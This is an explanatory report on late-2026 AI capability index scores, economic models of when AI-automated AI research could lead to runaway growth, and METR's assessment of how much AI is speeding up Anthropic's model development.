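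Todd suggested several results to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend. Fable 5 beat it by only half a point in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both fell about two points below it in July. Globaia, using METR's data, puts the longest time horizon in April at roughly 17 hours. That is close to the pace since 2023, a doubling every 129 days, which would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a little under 17 by early April. Todd had expected about 40 hours. METR considers measurements this long unreliable, so they don't rule out a leap, but they don't support one either.

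### Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026

Fable 5.2 is a much stronger candidate for a second trend break. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's scores, gives it 174, and thezvi reports Epoch's figure as 173.4. If scores had risen from Astra's 167 at 14 points a year, they would have reached about 170 by mid-November. The line Epoch fitted to earlier models is lower, at 168.0 on 12 November, because Astra was already above it. Fable 5.2 is between 3 and 6 points above expectations, depending on which score and projection are used.

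Its score of 173.4 is 5.4 points from Epoch's line, or about four and a half months of progress at the usual pace. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The 13 record-setting models used to fit the line were all within about 2.2 points of it.

Epoch's 90 percent prediction interval still runs from 164.5 to 174.1 on that date, so either figure for Fable 5.2 is just inside it. The interval is much wider than the scatter of past records because it also allows for errors in the index. Epoch resampled the ECI 500 times, fitted a new trend each time and added the typical scatter around each trend. Epoch designed the interval for the next record after June, which was Astra's. A score near the edge is less surprising when more than one new record is checked against the interval.

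The errors in individual scores are also large compared with the apparent jump. Fable 5's 90 percent interval extends about 3 points to either side. If Astra and Fable 5.2 have independent errors of that size, a true gain of the expected 2.7 points would appear as a gain of 6.4 or more about one time in eleven. But the two models share many benchmarks, so their errors probably partly cancel, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

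The apparent acceleration varies widely with the starting point used to measure the pace. The table uses 173.4 for Fable 5.2 and 12 November as its date.

| Starting model | Release date | ECI score | Points a year from there to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 33 |

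All four figures depend on the same final score, so the apparent rise in pace may come from that one score. A single high score raises the annual rate more when the period is shorter. Steady progress of 14 points a year, followed by one model 5.4 points above the trend line, would produce almost the same figures in the first three rows.

### How far could a refit move the score?

Fable 5.2's score may change when Epoch AI next refits the index. Epoch AI also uses some results reported by developers, who may choose flattering ones. It limits this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

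A past revision suggests how large the change is likely to be. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch's data soon after its release in November 2025, and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. The same 0.9-point drop would still leave Fable 5.2 more than 4 points above the line.

A change in the scale could matter more. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, but the original March 2023 version scored 126.2 in Epoch AI's September data. The dashboard may have used the June 2023 version, which scored 121.9. If Epoch AI instead lowered the March version's score by about 4 points, other scores outside the fixed range of 130 to 150 could also have moved. Part of Fable 5.2's lead over the September line might then come from comparing two editions of the index.

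The comparison with the runner-up avoids this problem because both scores are from the same edition. thezvi gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 169.8, 3.6 points behind Fable 5.2 and almost exactly what the old pace predicts from Astra's score. That lead equals three months of normal progress. But the evidence for a second break in the public frontier comes from one model from one company, as it did with Mythos.

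Fable 5.2 improved more on some tests than on others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, it scored 74.6 percent, compared with 58.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68 for Astra. On the general Terminal-Bench, it beat Opus 5.5 by only 67.6 to 66.4, and on ProgramBench it lost to Opus 5.5 by 85.6 to 91.2. thezvi found a large gain on the Remote Labor Index but thought Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. How much a combined index jumps therefore depends on which tests it includes and how it weights them.

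A larger training run is also a less obvious explanation for Fable 5.2 than it was for Mythos. Todd inferred Mythos's size from its high price, and Fable 5.2 is cheaper than its predecessor. But prices also depend on efficiency and competition, so the lower price does not establish how much computing Anthropic used.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025, which offers some support for a lasting acceleration. But this assessment is not fully independent of the November reading. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that model is a variant of one METR had already examined inside Anthropic. The public score helps confirm that the model is strong, but METR's estimate already partly reflected that strength. Globaia reports that the speed-up fell from 1.9-fold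 to 1.4-fold when METR added other companies' models to its calculation. That could again mean that Anthropic had been catching up, although METR also considered the possibility that other companies' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks.

Later releases can show whether the November result was a single jump or part of a faster trend. At the old pace, Epoch's September line will reach 173.4 around the end of March 2027. If no model has clearly beaten Fable 5.2 by then, the November result will look like progress that arrived a few months early. If the frontier instead keeps rising from 173.4 at twice the old pace, it will be near 184 by the same date, far above what Epoch's errors and ordinary refits could plausibly explain.

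## When does AI that helps build AI lead to runaway growth?

Growth runs away only if AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general. When the equation is applied to AI, the outcome depends largely on one number, the returns parameter *r*. If *r* is above 1, a fully automated research loop accelerates, and if it is below 1, the loop slows down.

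### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing or, on the usual simplifying assumption, run twice as many copies of it on the same chips. Jones's equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here *k* is a constant and *R* is research input, which includes people, AI systems and the computing they use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up as *R* grows. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, doubling the input makes research only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate from the same research input.

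Steady progress therefore takes more and more human researchers as long as humans do the research. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that software doubles *r* = λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input over a period of steady progress gives an estimate of *r*.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and lowers it if λ is smaller.

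In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 0.8 (β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 40 months | 10 years | 25 years |

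With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. Any number of doublings therefore fits within 41 months, and the curve is a hyperbola with a singularity at 41 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, so software keeps improving without limit, but more slowly than exponentially.

Software could still improve dramatically for a few years if r is below 1. The table starts with a 12-month doubling, but the switch to AI researchers could itself cause a jump in research input, R. If R rose tenfold, the first doubling would take 1.2 months instead. With r = 0.8, progress would then slow, but software would improve about 10,000-fold in less than five years before the doubling time returned to 12 months. The size of the initial jump can therefore matter more to what people experience than whether r is high enough for the loop to sustain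 itself.

The equation also leaves out gains in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which derives the condition in the same way, calls the loop a "labour explosion" because it produces more AI labour of the same quality. The result is arguably a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors smarter.

### When people still do part of the research

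Full automation is the simplest case, but it does not describe the present. Suppose that doubling A raises research input by only a factor of 2^s, where *s* is between 0 and 1. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(sλ−β), and growth accelerates only if s × r is above 1. With r = 2, this happens once s passes one half, but with r = 0.8, no value of s in this range is enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows a way to measure s. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, increasing an input by 1 percent raises research by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. If r = 2, the loop would start to accelerate once AI labour made up more than half of research spending, a share that no company publishes.

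The same rule explains why doubling researchers' productivity makes AI progress much less than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pay for research staff makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Doubling staff productivity therefore multiplies total research input by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. If λ = 1, software then improves about 26 percent faster, and if λ is smaller, so is the gain.

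Software is also only one source of progress. In the figures the paper collects, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing used to train models grows four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 42 percent of the combined growth. If software progress speeds up by 26 percent while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by 11 percent.

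The calculation also works in reverse, from overall progress to worker productivity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 as showing that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they stress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With the shares above, that overall speed-up would take software progress at 2.7 times its usual pace, which would require workers to be about 19 times as productive. If labour made up half of research input instead of a third, workers would need to be only seven times as productive. Confusing the two kinds of speed-up can therefore produce errors of a factor of four or more.

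### Compute for experiments and for training

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other work that never directly reached a product. An automated laboratory with a million AI researchers could still be limited by its supply of chips.

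How much this would slow the loop depends on whether labour can replace computing. If a project needs six days of thinking and programming and then four days of waiting for experiments, researchers who work ten times as fast finish in 4.6 days, which is 2.2 times the old pace. Even infinitely fast researchers would need four days. The growth equation with fixed shares gives a larger gain. With an exponent of 0.6 for labour, a tenfold increase in labour quadruples the pace, and there is no upper limit. Better researchers might fit this equation if they chose more informative experiments or ran them on smaller models.

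The evidence doesn't settle the matter. The best-known attempt compared how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its results as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. Since this would be expensive, they propose instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

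Training compute might be a separate bottleneck. The equation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but research has found that many past improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case the paper considers, algorithms above a certain level are useless until there is a bigger computer to run them on. If a company then stopped adding chips, its models would eventually stop improving, however many new ideas its AI researchers had. A milder possible explanation for the finding is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected computing to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped.

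### The time it takes to go round the loop

The 16-day doubling in the table is hard to take literally because AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, rewriting the program around a model can take seconds, designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher, so they would probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

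A true singularity needs infinitely many rounds of improvement before some date, so the time per round must shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. Larger improvements per round can't make up for rounds of fixed length. If every round took six months and each improved AI by a bigger factor than the last, growth would be faster than any exponential but still finite on every date.

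If rounds have a minimum length, growth in the r = 2 case stops accelerating once they reach it. Suppose each round doubles A and takes at least three months. The first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Every later doubling takes three months, so growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential, at 16-fold a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a path of this kind as plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration as AI takes over (the only stage that is a take-off), exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau as AI nears some limit.

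Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be extremely fast, but it wouldn't imply a singularity if the rate kept rising by ten points a month. The paper adds that progress could be dangerous without accelerating. If AI permanently sped up research tenfold and the shape of the curve stayed the same, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human-led research.

### Limits to the method

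Automation may also work well on some parts of AI development and badly on others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each taking half of the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing to 55 percent of its original level, raising overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". While it lasts, measured progress could meet the condition for a runaway loop, but progress would then stall because AI cannot improve the other process.

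*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples. Many observers have noticed that agents contribute to advanced research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. A company that sets agents to work on a neglected problem may see large gains in the first weeks, but those gains don't show that the agents can find harder improvements.

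Running more agents may not solve this problem. In October, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents finish many separate problems sooner, but that adding agents brings rapidly diminishing gains in how hard a problem they can solve. If so, λ in the equation would be lower for AI systems than for human researchers, perhaps because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Estimates of r from human research would then be too high for an automated laboratory. Naam acknowledges that there are still few experiments on large groups of agents.

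Data could also limit the loop. For work that a program can check, including much of AI research, AI can generate endless practice problems and keep the correct solutions as training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argued in July that extending these gains to other work will probably require new methods that let models learn from far fewer examples. On that view, AI could improve rapidly at AI research while lagging at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover the missing learning methods itself.

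### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues are nine economists and AI researchers, two of whom work at METR. They use a three-part calculation to work out how much one extra ECI point must raise research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

- Research returns. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the number of researchers and the supply of computing have also grown roughly threefold a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r = 1.
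- The cost of a point. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by 2.72 goes with an increase of about 6.5 ECI points. If better algorithms are worth as much as more computing, one point requires about 15 percent more efficiency.
- The value of a point. With r = 1, a 15 percent gain in efficiency makes further gains about 15 percent harder to find. A model one point better must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent to keep up the pace, and by more to increase it.

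In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. By this estimate, the feedback loop existed but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

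The 15 percent depends on r, which is very uncertain in the published estimates. The next table keeps the paper's method and its threefold growth in research inputs. It changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress, using figures from the paper.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by | Resulting r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
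| 3-fold (pretraining, the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the bottom row, 9 percent is more than enough, so changing a single disputed input can reverse the conclusion. Other evidence would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress is not speeding up to match, each unit of research achieves less.

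The 9 percent is probably too high as a measure of research effort. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate, and the gain is in workers' productivity, which is only part of research input. With labour at a third of the total, a fourfold gain raises research input 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent a point, which is below every threshold in the table. The sceptical conclusion is therefore safer for the period as a whole than the comparison between 9 and 15 suggests.

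The weakest part of this calculation is its use of an average. If productivity had risen only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain had come in the last six, each of those six would have raised productivity by about 18 percent. The paper says the value of a point is likely rising, and gives the example that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A calculation from averages over 15 months or more can't show whether the latest models have passed the threshold for runaway growth.

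The paper suggests another way to estimate the same quantity. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computing implies that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. For a point to raise total research by 15 percent, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending at the high end of that range, and all of it at the low end. These estimates are rough because they date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks, but they indicate how far automation might have to go before a loop with r = 1 could run away.

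In a July note (METR, 2026), team members Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's factor of five to ten

Naam (2026) was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writing on 27 September that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His comparison chart links to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as its model. Their published figures, 9 and 15 percent, imply that the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger, so his estimate depends on a much lower value for what AI adds to research.

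The same model can easily produce such a value. If one ECI point is worth 30 percent more AI labour, and AI labour makes up 5 to 10 percent of research input, a point raises research input by 1.5 to 3 percent. The threshold of 15 percent is five to ten times higher. Most of the gap in this example exists because AI does so little of the research, and that share can grow quickly.

Naam supports his view with evidence that AI still does little research on its own. OpenAI's models completed only 86 percent of even its shortest internal research tasks without human help, and an Anthropic chart of AI's role in its research showed no tasks at the fully autonomous level. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns would still diminish once humans were no longer involved. In the equation,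 he expects r to stay below 1 even when s reaches 1. Data on today's mixture of human and AI work can support his claim about AI's current limits much better than his prediction about full autonomy.

### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson has modelled the same loop since 2023, with more worrying results. His early model, as *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises it, estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. In the model, better software makes each chip do more work, which allows more research into improving the software. Whether that loop converges or diverges again depends on how λ compares with β.

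Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth in 2025, considered whether AI could become far more capable through better software alone. Sceptics had often said that an explosion would have to wait for new chip factories. The first table covers this software-only case, with the number of chips held constant. It requires r to be above 1 and AI that can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the results.

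In 2026 Davidson and three economists added money to the model. Better AI earns revenue, companies spend the revenue on chips and data, and these produce better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, growth accelerates if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. With 0.6 from software, 0.3 from buying training compute and data, and 0.2 from buying compute for research, the total would be 1.1. The software loop would die out on its own, but the combined loops would not, so an r below 1 does not rule out a take-off.

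But the economic loops are slower, because companies have to earn or borrow the money and then wait for buildings, chips and electricity. These loops also depend on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Lifland and colleagues also use a toy model of Davidson's that predicts superintelligence in around a year if there is a software-only singularity. The model assumes a runaway loop and calculates how long it would take, so its result isn't evidence that the loop will run away.

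### What METR's report changes

Both sceptical estimates came out before the November report in which METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. This makes a very weak loop harder to believe, at least at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer that recent ECI points have each raised research productivity by a larger factor than earlier points did. Estimates based on averages are most vulnerable to this kind of change.

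A doubling of speed at Anthropic doesn't show that the condition for runaway growth is met, because the condition concerns what would happen if people and chips stopped increasing, and both were still growing there. The doubling could also be a single step, followed by steady progress at the higher pace. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no clear bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding from the public version of the report. Outsiders therefore can't check the part that bears most directly on λ, β and the supply of computing.

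Some critics dispute how much of the speed-up AI caused. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of a lack of rigour, partly because of the redactions, or observed that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company would also speed up if it bought more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

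Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes the wider argument as it stood after the report. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would mean β is above zero, which is compatible with a runaway loop because r can exceed 1 whenever λ is larger than β. In the r = 2 column of the first table, for example, ideas get harder to find throughout. Their result makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were not getting harder to find, but ruling one out depends on the ratio of λ to β.

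By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated researchers to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because they work ten times as fast and never stop. He also argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to better than the best humans within a few years because they could check their answers and practise. Fifty times the work is a jump in R. It would bring a burst of progress under any value of r if experiments could keep up, but the burst wouldn't necessarily sustain itself.

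Naam kept his position later in November, after Lifland and colleagues published their update. He wrote that between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time had grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. He relied on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had released nothing as detailed. His evidence and METR's therefore come largely from different companies, and both could be accurate if Anthropic has automated more of its research than its rivals have.

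Better measurements of today's loop would narrow the disagreement but not end it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how AI's rate of improvement changes with its level over the whole future, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude one. A loop that is too weak now may strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, or a strong enough one may run into a shortage of chips. The paper still counts a strong loop today as evidence for an explosion. It recommends also tracking how the loop's strength is changing and how long companies take to get from one generation of models to the next, and suggests that governments might require companies to report it.

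## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in its research. METR reached both conclusions after eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. The assessment covers only Anthropic, and the scores of OpenAI's released models show no similar change since GPT-5.

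Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.4-fold to 12-fold, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 relative to earlier growth, using all developers' models |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | Growth in AECI scores relative to earlier growth, using Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
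| About 2 | METR's overall judgement of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving |
| 8 | Code that Anthropic's staff merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, relative to 2021–2024 |
| 12 | Staff members' own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them |

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work done from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. According to the list that thezvi reproduces, they also saw headcounts, internal surveys, the amount of code written, and the company's spending on running AI agents. They interviewed about 15 staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Brinsa (2026) points out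 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on the missing evidence. thezvi infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

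Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two further disclosures. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies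 by criticising the redactions.

### The slope since October 2025

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

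The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and, as Brinsa explains, leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate varies because the scale, like that of every such index, has no unit. If the hardest tasks lie closer together in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, a model that solves a few more of them has improved less than its score implies. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks.

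METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some members disagreed. The team had reason to be sceptical at the start, because research tends to run into diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large acceleration without more of it would require a remarkable increase in something else.

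The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR says it may therefore have overestimated the acceleration, since progress on messier work could be slower. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the tests.

### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic gave METR the scores for three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline using the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

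These models matter because the released ones fit two explanations. Progress may have been faster since late 2025, or Claude Mythos Preview may have been a single jump, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Anthropic's figures from the spring somewhat supported a jump. Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier leading models, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it.

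After a single jump, newer models should follow a line parallel to the old one, but the unreleased models scored too high for that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, because METR's includes the unreleased models.

The data may reflect both a one-time jump and a lasting speed-up. dprkay redrew METR's graph with the help of an AI model and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches the data quite well. From a base of 15 points a year, that slope adds about 24 points a year, compared with 29 in the simpler fit with a 1.9-fold slope. The other 5 points would be part of the one-time jump. This is an informal check of a published graph, but it gives a reason not to extend the 1.9-fold slope far into the future.

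The same graph roughly shows how far ahead the internal models were. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, a lead of about three weeks at the new pace.

### Why more training compute is not the explanation

Training compute at AI companies grows every year, so it could explain a steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of model development and is confident that no such change caused the acceleration.

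A rough calculation shows why a large enough change in pace would be hard to miss. Suppose training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the typical figures in economic models of the feedback loop. Together they multiply effective compute by 13.5 each year. Doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or about 182-fold. If algorithms still improved threefold, training compute would have to grow about 61-fold to reach that.

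Ruling out training compute still leaves several causes besides AI, such as more chips for experiments, more or better researchers, or an unusually productive method. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that each idea used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI they now try far more of them.

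METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, that share implies AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. If the true overall speedup is 1.3 times, AI alone would make it about 1.24 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

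Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. Working alone, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

METR has little confidence in its finding that there will be no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, because its view kept changing as it received more detailed information.

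### Did the reasoning-model speed-up reach Anthropic late?

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that METR had measured a delayed repeat of an earlier speed-up. On this account, the 2024 trend break was a break in OpenAI's progress, caused by large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models. OpenAI led the frontier at the time, so its trend and the industry's became almost the same. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so help from agents may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

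Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table uses 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. The last score in each company's series comes from a later edition of the index than most of the other scores.

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 16 |
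| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 24 |

The table supports part of the argument. Each company has one clear break, and Anthropic's appears in public data even without the AECI. OpenAI also uses coding agents in its research, yet its pace has hardly changed since GPT-5. That is hard to explain if AI assistance now doubles the speed of any laboratory that uses it heavily.

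But Anthropic was already gaining about 14 points a year before its break, almost as much as OpenAI gained after its own, so a delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up would not obviously bring Anthropic to 24 points a year. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's earlier slope as only a bit higher than OpenAI's, and a baseline that included Anthropic's 2023 models might show that. METR itself warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The timing also fits a delayed speed-up poorly, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about nine months before Opus 4.5.

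Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but she reads METR as saying that AI is the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Keeping up a faster pace takes ever more research effort, but Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate.

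OpenAI's record weakens that inference. Its pace stayed at about 15 points a year for the first year after the 2024 break, when AI could do far less research. A new training method with plenty of room for growth can evidently sustain a faster pace for at least a year. The case that AI is the main cause at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on evidence the public can't see.

### Why 12-fold productivity is weak evidence

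In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They answered in informal Slack polls by adding emoji reactions to a message. METR treated the results as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

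In early 2025, METR tested how well programmers judge their own speed. Its trial had 16 experienced developers work on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, which would mean they had worked 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI, which means they worked 0.84 times as fast.

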